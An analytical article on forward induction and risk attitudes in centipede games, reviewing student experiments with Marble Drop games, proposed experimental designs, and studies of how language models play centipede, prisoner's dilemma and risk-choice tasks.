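| Country | Game 2 compared with Game 1 | Game 1′ compared with Game 1 | Game 4 compared with Game 3 | Game 3′ compared with Game 3 |
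| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| India | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Israel | 1.12 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Forward induction predicts values well below 1 in the first two columns. Only the Dutch students clearly showed this, and only for Game 2. If 60% of them continued in Game 1, the drop would mean that about 45% continued in Game 2. The Indian students continued almost equally often in both games, and the Israeli students continued slightly more often in Game 2.

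Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the Israeli students may have distrusted the computer or found its first move confusing. That is a lot to infer from a small reversal. The gap between Games 1 and 2 differed significantly between Israel and the Netherlands, but the Israeli value of 1.12 is close to no difference.

The comparison with Game 1′ is a bigger problem for forward induction. If students took *b* in Game 1 as a sign that *f* would follow, they should have continued more often than in Game 1′, where they had no such sign. The Dutch students continued about equally often in both. The Indian and Israeli students continued more often in Game 1′, which many students also did in the first experiment. No group became clearly more willing to continue because C had given up 4 marbles; the Dutch students only became less willing to continue when C had given up 2.

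### What students could have learned from the computer

The Dutch students may have learned this difference from experience. In Game 2 of the second experiment, the computer always played *e* at its second node, so a student who continued got 1 marble every time. In Game 1, a student who continued could get 4 marbles every time if the computer behaved as the instructions described.

Students saw how many marbles they had won after each game. Redrawing the games changed the position of the trapdoors but not the number of marbles in each bin. A student could have noticed that the computer went on after giving up 4 blue marbles and stopped after giving up 2. Following that rule leads to the same choices as forward induction, even if the student never thinks about why the computer played *b*.

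Feedback could also have affected Games 3 and 4, though less strongly. In Game 3, as in Game 1, *b* followed by *e* is not the best reply to any plan, so the computer should always have played *f*. In Game 4, both *e* and *f* can be best replies. Students sometimes reached the last node there, so continuing can't always have earned them 1 marble.

Learning, unlike forward induction, could explain why the Dutch students continued about as often in Game 1′ as in Game 1, if the computer often played *f* in Game 1′ too. Each student's first play of each game would be a cleaner test, because the student would have no results from that game to learn from, but the published regressions combine all the rounds.

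Other evidence counts against learning as the explanation. If the computer followed the same program in all three countries, the Israeli and Indian students had the same chance as the Dutch students to learn when it would stop, but they played Games 1 and 2 in much the same way. And in the first experiment, the number of students who followed the forward-induction pattern hardly rose from the first half to the second. Feedback may therefore explain part of the Dutch result but not all of it. With only 50 students per country, some of the difference between countries may also be chance.

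### What the students said about risk

Ghosh and colleagues drew their main conclusion from what students wrote after the second experiment. Students looked at a picture of Game 4, chose a direction at each of its four nodes, including the computer's two, and explained why. The researchers then labelled students as risk-taking or risk-averse, and labelled the risk attitude students attributed to the computer.

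Ghosh and colleagues labelled 40 of the 50 students as risk-taking, and found that 39 described the computer as risk-taking. Many students saw nothing puzzling in *b*, because they thought the computer was taking a chance to get more marbles. The researchers concluded that students' stated strategies depended mostly on their own attitudes to risk and those they attributed to the computer, and sometimes also on a wish to cooperate or compete.

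To see whether these labels matched behaviour, they applied latent class analysis to the students' choices in Games 3 and 4. They left out Games 1 and 2 because students almost never chose *h* in Game 1 and never reached the last node in Game 2. The analysis found three classes:

| Share of students | Usual first choice | Usual choice at the last node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | continue | *g*, leaving the computer 1 marble |
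| 34% | continue | *h*, giving the computer 6 marbles |
| 20% | stop | *g*, leaving the computer 1 marble |

Of the 41 students in the two classes that usually continued, 37 had the risk-taking label. Of the nine in the class that usually stopped, seven had the risk-averse label. Fifteen of the 19 students who usually chose *h* had the cooperative label, compared with five of the other 31.

The match between the labels and the choices shows that students were consistent, but it doesn't show that a liking for risk made them continue. The researchers assigned the labels partly from the decisions that students made in the questionnaire. A student who usually continued in Game 4 would probably also continue in a picture of Game 4, and would then get the risk-taking label. To show that risk attitudes drove the choices, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of risk attitude, such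 as choices between lotteries.

Continuing doesn't require a liking for risk either, since even a moderately risk-averse P should continue if *e* and *f* seem equally likely. Still, Ghosh and colleagues conclude in a poster on the three-country study that most students in each country were risk-seeking.

Some players may have continued without weighing a gamble. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work by Meijering and colleagues on a rule called a "simple risk-taking strategy". A player following this rule continues if the largest payoff still available is greater than the payoff from stopping. In Game 1, P would get 2 marbles by stopping but sees a possible 4 ahead, so P continues. If P thinks that the computer follows the same rule, P expects it to pass up 3 marbles for a chance of 6. Neither player considers how likely the larger payoff is, so calling this a risk attitude is misleading.

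The three-country study tested one prediction about risk that was based on national scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede rather than on the students' own choices. These scores rate Israel highest for avoiding uncertainty, followed by the Netherlands and then India. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expected Israeli students to stop most often and Indian students least often, but they found no significant overall difference between the countries. This is only weak evidence against risk attitudes as an explanation, because a national score is a poor guide to the attitudes of the students who took part.

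Some students continued in Game 1 but stopped in Game 2, perhaps because *b* made the computer look bolder in Game 1. If so, students should also have continued more often in Game 1 than in Game 1′, but they didn't.

The labels for the computer are also difficult to interpret because they are so broad that nearly any explanation of its moves counts as a statement about risk. Twelve of the 50 students described it as both risk-taking and risk-averse, and every student's description got at least one of the two labels.

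One of those twelve said the computer would continue at the start because "2 would not be enough" when it could get 3 or 6, and would then take the 3 because going further was too risky. Ghosh and colleagues record this as attributing risk-seeking and then risk aversion to the computer. But the student had also explained *b* by comparing what the computer gave up with what it could still get, which is how forward induction begins. In Game 4, P can either stop or continue under that reasoning. The questionnaire didn't use Game 1, where the same reasoning would have led to a single answer.

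## Measurements that could separate the explanations

Written answers like that student's can't show which explanation is right, because the same words fit both forward induction and a belief about the computer's taste for risk. The explanations differ on what, if anything, P learns from C's first move.

Games 1, 2 and 1′ are identical from P's first node onward. A P who learns nothing from *b* should continue equally often in all three, however bold or cautious P is. If P does learn something from *b*, P's choices should differ:

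| How P decides | Game 1 compared with Game 2 | Game 1 compared with Game 1′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward induction | no difference | no difference |
| P's own attitude to risk, with fixed odds for C's next move | no difference | no difference |
| A fixed attitude to risk that P attributes to C | no difference | no difference |
| Forward induction | P continues more in Game 1 | P continues more in Game 1 |
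| "C gave up a sure payoff, so C likes gambles" | P continues more in Game 1 | P continues more in Game 1 |
| "C made a sacrifice, so I owe C something" | P continues more in Game 1 | P continues more in Game 1 |

If P continues equally often in all three games, which is roughly what many students in Groningen did, that counts against forward induction. But a difference between the games wouldn't establish forward induction, because the explanations in the last two rows predict the same difference.

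### Three ways to read the same move

*b* is much stronger evidence of a taste for gambling in Game 1 than in Game 2. A P who notices this has more reason to expect *f* in Game 1 than in Game 2. In Game 1′, P has seen no move and has to guess.

Gratitude leads to the same choices. C gave up more in Game 1 than in Game 2, and in both games *b* gave P the chance to take 2 marbles instead of 1. P can repay C by continuing, which lets C take 3 marbles instead of the 1 C gets if P stops. Ghosh and colleagues raise a related possibility, that students saw *b* as a first step towards cooperation and towards the ending with the largest total.

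If P infers a risk attitude from *b*, forward induction and risk attitudes are hardly rival explanations, since both require P to ask why C gave up the sure payoff. With forward induction, P infers C's plan for this game only, whereas a taste for gambling is a trait C would take into other games. Feeling indebted to C affects what P wants and needn't change P's forecast of what C will do.

A careful P will often make the same forecast whether P reasons from C's plan or from C's tastes. Anyone who would give up 4 marbles for a gamble between 6 and 1 would also give up 3 for it at the same odds, whatever their attitude to risk. So even a P who thinks only about C's tastes has good reason to expect *f* in Game 1. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need situations in which a plan and a taste lead to different forecasts.

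### Measuring what P expects and what P will risk

P's choice depends on how likely P thinks *f* is and on how likely *f* must be for P to continue. To measure the belief, experimenters could ask P for a percentage and pay for accuracy. To measure the threshold, they could offer P a choice between a sure 2 marbles and a lottery that gives 4 with a stated probability and 1 otherwise, then vary the probability to find where P switches to the lottery. This is a proposal derived from the payoffs of Game 1. General risk tests agree only weakly with one another, and this method avoids that problem by using the gamble P faces in the game. P may still treat a person's choice differently from a draw with the same odds.

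If P needs a 45% chance and reports 70% in Game 1 but 40% in Game 1′, then *b* changed P's forecast, and P's own attitude to risk can't explain the difference. The level of the forecast also helps separate the explanations, because forward induction should bring it close to 100%, while a P who thinks C is choosing at random should report about 50%. Students in Groningen could answer only that one direction was more likely or that both were equally likely, which is too coarse to show the level.

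Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured utilities and beliefs this way in six-node centipede games. Players compared each outcome with a lottery between a very good outcome and a very bad one. The utility was the chance of the very good outcome that made the player indifferent between the lottery and the outcome being valued. Players also reported how likely they thought the other player was to stop at each remaining node, and to be acting rationally.

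Each person played the same game four times with different partners, and Healy took these measurements in the last two. He ran three main versions with different payoffs:

| Version | Players | Continuing at the first node risks | It can gain | Altruistic utilities | Games in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 54 | $1 | $5 | 43.7% | none ended in the first three nodes |
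| High risk | 36 | $2 | $1 | 8.9% | over two thirds ended in the first two nodes |
| Winner takes nearly all | 62 | $14 | $4 | 8.7% | 68% ended at the first node |

Healy calls a player altruistic at a node if continuing is at least as good for them as stopping, whatever the other player does next, and better in at least one case. In the low-risk version, many players preferred to give up a dollar so that the other player could gain six. Players with these preferences continued in 89.7% of the decisions Healy observed, which gave selfish players a good reason to continue too.

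The measured utilities and beliefs explained most decisions to continue in the low-risk version, where 211 of 244 were the best choice over the next few nodes, given what the player had reported. In the winner-takes-nearly-all version, only 8 of 36 were. Healy suspects that a few players who reported carelessly account for many of the rest. But if a player's measured beliefs and utilities can't explain a choice, experimenters can't use them to tell whether forward induction or risk attitudes led to it.

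Healy's 2024 draft includes a four-node version with a constant pot, so Iriberri and colleagues' objection about growing pots doesn't apply to the draft. The vast majority of first players in that version stopped at once. This fits Healy's account, in which players continue out of altruism only when it costs them little.

### Beliefs after a surprise

Forward induction concerns how beliefs change after an unexpected move, and Healy had little data on this. In the low-risk version, nobody was sure both that the other player was rational and that the other player would stop, so nobody was surprised when the other player continued. In the winner-takes-nearly-all version, he could compare second players' beliefs before and after a surprising first move in only ten cases. The few who had been fairly sure that the first player was rational and would stop did not lose confidence in the first player's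 rationality, and some became more confident of it.

That fits forward induction, but the ten cases are a skewed sample. When a second player responded by stopping, the game was over and Healy couldn't ask for a forecast. The sample therefore leaves out players who became more pessimistic and took the money immediately.

*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) avoided this problem by asking for beliefs separately from choices. At the University of Pittsburgh, 120 students played 15 rounds of a three-node game. Player A could take 20 points and leave 10 for Player B. If A continued, B could take 40 and leave A with 10. If B also continued, A could either take 40 and leave B with 30 or take 25 and leave B with 45. Half the students instead played a version in which the pot stayed at 50 points.

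In the growing-pot game, a rational A will take the 40 at the last node, so continuing at the start makes sense only if A expects B to continue. After seeing A continue, a B who reasons forwards should be certain that A expects this and plans to take the 40. B should then stop, because 40 is more than 30. Backward induction also has B stop, so in this game B's beliefs could separate the two kinds of induction, though B's choice couldn't.

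Wang asked each B to divide 100% among six possibilities, each pairing one of three plans A might have with one of two predictions A might have made about B. Any B who got to move did this again after learning that A had continued. Very few then put all 100% on the pairing that forward induction picks out. Wang concludes that once A had left the backward-induction path, B players could hardly keep believing that A was rational and thought B was rational.

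This is evidence against forward induction, but by a strict standard that counted a B who was 90% sure of the right combination as a failure. Wang also paid for forecasts using a formula that gives only risk-neutral people an incentive to answer honestly. A risk-averse B who was nearly sure would spread the percentages to be safe, so risk attitudes could have distorted the measured beliefs. And the students chose their moves before they learned what A had done, so the experiment can't show whether those who drew the inference would have acted on it.

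Play in the two versions also differed before any surprise. First players chose the best reply to their own forecast more often with a constant pot (*p* = 0.02), and second players probably did too (*p* = 0.09). Wang attributes this to players in the growing-pot game who want a larger total. If B thinks A may be such a player, A's decision to continue is rational, and B cannot infer from it whether A has misjudged B.

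### Paying in lottery tickets

Experimenters can also try to remove risk attitudes instead of measuring them. They pay players in tickets for a draw with a single fixed prize. Suppose each marble in Game 1 is worth a 10% chance of the prize. Stopping gives P a 20% chance. If P thinks *f* has probability *p*, continuing gives

0.4*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.3*p*.

This is more than 0.2 when *p* is above one third, whatever the shape of P's utility for money, because the only possible results are winning the prize and not winning it. The same holds for C, who should play *f* whenever the chance of *h* is above 40%.

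With payment in tickets, then, *b* reveals nothing about C's taste for gambling with money, but it still reveals C's plan, because 3 tickets are fewer than 4. If P still continued more in Game 1 than in Game 1′ when playing for tickets, an inferred risk attitude would be a poor explanation of the difference. Using tickets in Game 1 is also a proposal.

Tickets may not work as intended. Players paid in tickets in Jack Ochs's games seemed about as risk-averse as players paid in cash. The method requires people to combine the probabilities as in the formula above and to value a 10% chance exactly half as much as a 20% chance. People who overweight small chances don't do this, and others may think of tickets as money. Healy's measurements rely on the same principle, since he also paid people in chances of a better outcome.

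Before the game, the experimenters could check each person's attitude to risk by offering a choice between 2 tickets for certain and a lottery that gives 4 tickets with a 40% chance and 1 ticket otherwise. The lottery gives 2.2 tickets on average, so someone who turns it down is still avoiding risk, and the experimenters shouldn't treat that person as risk-neutral in the game.

### Raising the outside option in small steps

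Games 1 and 2 differ by 2 marbles in what C can get at *a*. With so large a gap, a sudden change in P's behaviour looks the same as a gradual one. Experimenters could instead raise C's payoff at *a* a little at a time, paying in points so that they can use fractions of a marble, and leave the rest of the game alone. The design and its predictions are derived from the payoffs of Game 1:

| C's payoff at *a*, in marbles | How sure a risk-neutral C must be that P will continue, to plan *e* | Forward induction: P's choice | Highest *r* at which C would accept an even gamble on 6 or 1 instead |
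| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 50% | stop | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 75% | stop | 0.95 |
| 2.9 | 95% | stop | 0.57 |
| 3.1 | no belief is enough | continue | 0.38 |
| 3.5 | no belief is enough | continue | 0 |
| 4.0 | no belief is enough | continue | −0.56 |

Forward induction predicts a jump when C's payoff at *a* rises above the 3 marbles that C could get at *e*. Below 3, C might sensibly have played *b* to stop at *e*, but above 3, playing *b* makes sense only if C plans to play *f*. The experimenters should not set the payoff at *a* to exactly 3, because a C who was certain that P would continue would then be indifferent between *a* and the plan to stop at *e*.

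If P infers that C has a taste for gambling, P has no reason to react so sharply. The last column shows what P might then conclude about C, assuming C saw an even chance of reaching *h* and expected 1 marble otherwise. The limit on C's risk aversion falls steadily as C gives up more. Raising the amount given up from 2.9 to 3.1 lowers the limit by only 0.19, much less than raising it from 2.0 to 2.5. P's willingness to continue should therefore rise gradually, without a jump at 3.

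A jump would be strong evidence for forward induction, but a gradual rise would be harder to interpret. At 2.9, planning *e* makes sense only if C is almost certain that P will continue. A P who reasons forwards but less strictly than the theory requires may already find that plan unlikely and expect *f*. Group averages can also hide jumps if people misread the payoffs or make occasional mistakes. Experimenters would need enough rounds to analyse each person separately, and should withhold results until the end so that P can't learn when C stops.

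Raising C's payoff at *a* above 6 lets the same design test gratitude. No plan then gives C more than stopping would have, so neither forward induction nor a love of gambling provides a reason for *b*, though C's sacrifice is larger. If P becomes even more willing to continue, the likely reasons are gratitude or a belief that C is careless. P's stated forecast of *f* could help separate these, since a grateful P might continue even while expecting *e*.

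### What P expects from the same player elsewhere

If P has inferred a trait, P should also use it to predict C's choices outside the game. After C plays *b*, the experimenters could pause the game and ask P to bet on whether C will choose a sure 3 marbles or an even chance of 6 or 1 in a separate task. A P who has concluded that C likes gambles should bet that C will gamble more often after Game 1 than after Game 2, while a P who has inferred only a plan has no reason to do so.

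This test, also a proposal, can rule out an inferred taste for gambling but can't rule out forward reasoning. If P continues more in Game 1 but makes the same bets in both cases, an inferred taste for gambling isn't the reason. If the bets do change, P may still have reasoned forwards. A C who gives up 4 marbles must be confident of reaching *h*, or bold, or both, so a sensible P would learn something about C's boldness as well as C's plan.

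The test is sharper in the reverse order, where P first sees C turn down that lottery and take the sure 3, and then sees C play *b* in Game 1. If P treats C's caution as a fixed trait, P should expect C to take the 3 again at *e*. Forward induction still predicts *f*, because no attitude to risk can justify giving up 4 marbles to get 3. C's caution strengthens one part of the inference, because a cautious C must be more confident of reaching *h* to play *b* (90% sure if *r* is 2).

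Giving P this information would also let experimenters separate P's own attitude from the one P attributes to C, which they can't do if P assumes the two are the same. In Healy's experiment, players tended to assume that others were like themselves. Selfish players guessed that their opponent was selfish in 78% of cases, and altruistic players guessed altruism in 67%. Some of the Groningen students who described the computer as risk-taking may also have been projecting their own attitude onto it.

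Experimenters could isolate gratitude by replacing C after *b* with a new player, who would make C's remaining choice and get the same number of marbles as the original C. The new player's plan and tastes have nothing to do with *b*, so P couldn't use *b* to predict that player's choice, but P could still repay the original C for the sacrifice. Games 3 and 3′ offer a simpler test. P gets 4 marbles at both *g* and *h* in those games, so even slight gratitude should make P choose *h* more often after C plays *b* in Game 3 than in Game 3′, where C makes no sacrifice.

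One earlier attempt to bring out such motives had no visible effect. In *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, Crosetto and Mantovani (2012) showed 64 players what each decision to continue cost them and gave to the other player, so that the game looked like a series of gifts. Another 74 players got a formula for the payoffs, which didn't suggest giving but was harder to use than the usual diagram. Games lasted equally long in both groups. Players may have been grateful in both, but presenting the moves as gifts didn't make them more grateful.

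### Where players look

An eye-tracker could record whether P looks at the marbles at ending *a* after C plays *b*, when that ending can no longer be reached. P needs to know how many marbles C gave up there if P is interpreting C's move, but not if P is only weighing the gamble ahead.

The order in which P looks at the payoffs might provide further evidence. If P is using forward induction, P should compare C's payoff at *a* with C's payoff at *e*. If P is judging C's taste for gambling, P should compare C's payoff at *a* with the 6 and the 1 that C could get later. These predictions follow from what each inference requires, but they're less certain than the ones about choices, because people also look at numbers out of curiosity or habit.

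In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) tracked the eye movements of 23 psychology students playing Marble Drop games with three decision points. The students moved first and had to predict the computer's next move, which depended on its prediction of their final move. The payoffs were light and dark marbles instead of numbers, to discourage arithmetic. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time.

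Meijering and colleagues predicted the order in which students would look at the marbles under two methods. One was to reason backwards from the last decision. The other was to start at the first decision, move forward, and go back whenever a better outcome seemed to lie further back. The researchers then counted the changes needed to turn each observed sequence of looks into the nearest predicted one. The forward method with backtracking fitted significantly better. Students mostly compared marbles from left to right in the first two seconds, then in both directions about equally often.

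Forward reasoning of this kind concerns the order in which people examine a game. It differs from forward induction, which involves interpreting earlier moves, because these students had no earlier move to interpret. The result shows that people can reach the backward-induction answer without following the backward-induction procedure.

Gaze and choices can also favour different theories. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* (2015) describes a learning study by Knoepfle and colleagues in which one family of models best fitted people's choices, while another, similar to level-*k*, best fitted their eye movements. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* (2026) reports that attention to one's own options increases at a low level of sophistication, and attention to the opponent's options only at a much higher level. If that holds in centipede games,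 many players won't look at what C gave up, so they can't be using it.

### Choosing during play or in advance

Experimenters call play "hot" when people respond to a move they have just seen and "cold" when they commit to a plan beforehand. Cold play yields more data because each P gives an answer for every game, including those where C would have stopped.

In theory, the choice of method shouldn't matter for forward induction, because P's plan for Game 1 takes effect only if C plays *b*, so P can ask in advance what *b* would mean. But people may not think about a surprising move until it happens. If so, the difference between Games 1 and 2 should be larger in hot play.

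The direct comparisons in centipede games measured when people stop, not this inference. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, compared the methods in four games and found that people stopped earlier in hot play in two of them. Their *Online Supplement to "Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games"* gives the results round by round. With a constant pot, the difference held over all ten rounds combined (*p* = 0.01). In the standard game with a growing pot, it was clear in the first round (*p* = 0.02) but not over all ten (*p* = 0.12).

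The way experimenters ask for a plan may explain part of this. In Hu, Lin and colleagues' (2025) *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, 192 people played six centipede games by moving in turn, choosing at every node in advance, or picking a single stopping point in advance. Games ended at node 3.86 on average with each of the first two methods and at node 4.00 when people picked a stopping point. The difference was small but statistically significant against both other methods.

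Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how people imagine a player who chooses at random. In a six-node game, such a player stops at the first opportunity half of the time when choosing node by node, but picks the earliest stopping point only a quarter of the time when choosing from a list of three stopping points and "never stop". Anyone who thinks that others may be choosing at random will therefore expect them to continue for longer when they choose from a list, and will continue for longer too. The direction of the differences fitted this account in nearly every game, but their size didn't. The effect was no larger in the games designed to make it large, and the model did better once Hu and colleagues also allowed for ordinary mistakes.

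The same problem would arise in Game 1. P has three distinct plans: stop at *c*, continue and choose *g*, or continue and choose *h*. A P who picked at random from this list would continue two thirds of the time, but one who picked at random at each node would continue half the time. An experiment on forward induction that uses advance plans should therefore ask P for a decision at each node. In five of Hu and colleagues' six games, results from that method did not differ significantly from those of hot play.

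Experiments on other kinds of game give little reason to expect a large difference between hot and cold play. Brandts and Charness found none in how people responded to another player's favourable and unfavourable moves in two-person games. Their later survey, which Hu and colleagues summarise, covers 29 comparisons across many kinds of game, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine had mixed results. But most experiments of this kind test how people treat someone who has helped or hurt them. To learn whether people need to see *b* before they ask what C is planning, experimenters would have to run Games 1, 2 and 1′ both hot and cold and record P's forecast of *f* each time.

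## What language models do in centipede games and related tests

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people increasingly use them as agents that bargain, buy and plan on their behalf. Models are in some ways better experimental participants than students, because an experimenter can give a model the same game hundreds of times without it remembering earlier plays, and can sometimes read the probability of each possible answer directly.

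This would make it easy to ask a model for a forecast of C's next move, compare Games 1, 2 and 1′, and offer a matching lottery. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately and in other games. In centipede games, they have mainly recorded when models stop.

### Eight models in two centipede games

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a six-node game with a growing pot. Players A and B take turns, and whoever stops takes three quarters of the pot. The two versions differ only in what happens if nobody stops:

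| The game ends at | A gets | B gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node 1 (A stops) | 30 | 10 |
| Node 2 (B stops) | 20 | 60 |
| Node 3 (A stops) | 90 | 30 |
| Node 4 (B stops) | 40 | 120 |
| Node 5 (A stops) | 150 | 50 |
| Node 6 (B stops) | 60 | 180 |
| Nobody stops, "zero-end" version | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops, "fair-end" version | 140 | 140 |

Saponara and colleagues asked the model to answer with a single letter, one for stopping and another for continuing, and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They asked separately at every node and told the model which moves had led there. They also switched off reasoning, the working-out that many recent models write before they answer.

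OpenAI's GPT-5.1 continued at every node of the fair-end game. In the zero-end game, it became likely to stop only in the second half. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, was practically certain to stop from the third node on. Three smaller models (GPT-5.4 Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-31B) stopped almost every time at most nodes. GPT-5.4 Mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B were less likely to stop at the fourth node than at the nodes around it. Behavior differed more between models than between the two games, whereas people in an earlier experiment with the same games responded to the difference in endings.

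Some of the models didn't understand the game. On a comprehension test written for the human participants, most models had a more than 97% chance of answering every question correctly, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23% chance. The two GPT models nearly always failed a question about what B gets if B continues at node 2 and A then stops. B gets 30, half of what B could have had by stopping at node 2, and a model that doesn't know this can't weigh the risk of continuing. So although GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B played much as backward induction recommends, they probably hadn't solved the game.

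### What a stopping pattern leaves open

GPT-5.1's choices at the last two nodes of the fair-end game can't have depended on what it expected from the other player. At node 6, B gets 180 by stopping and 140 by continuing, and nobody moves afterwards. At node 5, A gets 150 by stopping and at most 140 by continuing. A selfish player would stop at both nodes, whatever they believed. Player B would continue at node 6 if they valued each of A's points at more than half of one of their own, so GPT-5.1's choice fits generosity. It also fits a taste for equal shares, or a habit of picking the answer that looks cooperative.

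At the earlier nodes, a player's best choice depends on both their beliefs and the payoffs. A selfish, risk-neutral player who plans to stop at their next turn should continue if the chance that the other player will also continue is above 14% at node 1, 33% at node 2, 45% at node 3 and 54% at node 4. A player who always put that chance at 40% would continue at nodes 1 and 2 and stop at node 3, much as GPT-5.4 did. A more risk-averse player who put the chance higher could do the same.

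These games can't separate forward from backward induction either, because both imply stopping at every node. Every model also reaches a given node through the same history, in which both players continued and gave up the same payoffs. To test whether that history affects a model's choice, researchers would need to change it while keeping the rest of the game the same, as Games 1, 2 and 1′ do.

### Giving models a set of values

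Saponara and colleagues also tested whether models would play more like people if they were given people's social preferences. They took 56 sets of human answers to a questionnaire about dividing points with a stranger. They presented each set to the models as choices already made, with the resulting score and a label such as "individualist", and told the models to act accordingly.

Higher scores mean more concern for the other person, and models with higher scores generally stopped less often. With all eight models pooled, the fitted chance of stopping at node 3 of the fair-end game falls from about 70% at a score of 8 to 35% at a score of 37. Both scores are common in the human sample. The exception was node 6 of the zero-end game, where generous players also have good reason to stop because continuing leaves both players with nothing.

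The assigned scores brought the models' behavior closer to people's. The average gap between the models' stopping probabilities and people's fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. But in the zero-end game, a player who tossed a coin at every node would still have matched people better than six of the eight models.

The models can evidently turn a description of someone's values into suitable moves, but this doesn't show that they have stable values of their own. When the models answered the questionnaire themselves, their scores shifted with the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to generous when the researchers asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of choosing for itself. The models' own scores also showed no relation to how they played.

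### Cooperation in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of these are centipede games, with six and ten nodes. Their results are not reported separately but form part of a "strategic depth" score, which ranges from 0.54 to 0.90 across the models. The centipede part of the score measures how often a model stops where backward induction implies it should, so a model that continues scores lower whatever its reason.

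The score also includes a flawed version of the 11–20 game. Both players get what they ask for if their requests add up to 20 or less; otherwise, only the player who asked for less gets their request. But each must ask for at least 11, so the total is always above 20. Affonso gives the equilibrium as 15 each, but either player would do better by asking for 14.

The clearest results come from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games that lasted ten rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The models knew which round was the last. These are the percentages of rounds in which some of them cooperated:

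| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Affonso's summary figure of 57% last-round cooperation for Anthropic's strongest models excludes Sonnet 4.5. It is also hard to compare with the 10–20% typical of people playing other people, because the models played against simple programs, including one that always defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after the opponent had defected, so the 57% partly reflects how many of the programs were still cooperating. Each of the stronger models also played each opponent only once in each game.

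The two Gemini models changed their behaviour when the other player could no longer respond. The Claude models mostly didn't, apart from Sonnet 4.5. We can't infer from either pattern what a model expected its opponent to do, because defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model could also behave like Gemini 3 Pro by following the textbook advice to defect in the last round.

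### Attitudes to risk

Affonso reports low risk-taking scores for 20 of the 25 models. The scores come from chicken, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to yield or drive straight, and the worst outcome occurs if neither yields. A model may yield because it dislikes risk, expects the other player to drive straight, or wants to avoid harming them. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which we want to separate.

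Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed the opponent. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations (a measure of how much the return varies). The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values an investment at

*μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

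where *μ* is the average return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, with *β* ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one investment returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20. The safer one is better if *β* is above about 0.0071, so Ministral would usually choose it and Qwen would usually choose the other.

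The models' choices were orderly in most respects. They rejected investments with both a lower return and a higher risk, and their preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A). But when two options were identical, most models favoured the one in a particular position on the list. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These effects matter most when the options are nearly equal in value, as they are for P in Game 1.

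We can't apply *β* directly to a centipede game, because the result depends on how we convert marbles into returns. Suppose Ministral played P in Game 1. Given its *β*, it should continue when the chance of *f* is above 34% if one marble counts as one percentage point of return, but above 51% if one marble counts as ten. An experimenter therefore has to measure risk attitude with the same payoffs as the game and similar wording.

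### Telling a model about its opponent

Several experiments compare how well models infer an opponent's thinking from its past moves with how well they choose when told how the opponent thinks.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026), the opponents reason a fixed number of steps, as in the level-*k* models described earlier. The games give each number of steps its own best reply, so a model's choice shows how far it reasoned. Four models, most of them reasoning before they answered, played opponents of ten different depths. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's depth, and in the other the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives the range of their scores:

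| Game | Correct when told the depth | Correct when inferring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–20 game with new numbers | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| 11–20 game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when told the depth, because it tended to stop one step short against deeper opponents. When the models had to infer the depth, all of them did badly in the last two games.

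The near-zero scores in the last game may be due more to the marking than to the models. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with random errors, which made the moves much noisier in some games than in others. By their formula, an opponent who reasons one step makes the intended move about 96% of the time in the new 11–20 game but only 41% of the time when dividing points. In the division game, the intended move is to demand 19, and the only reply marked correct is 18. But the opponent often demands less than 19, so a reply of 18 would earn about 5.9 points on average, while 15 would earn about 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the moves it saw would therefore get no credit.

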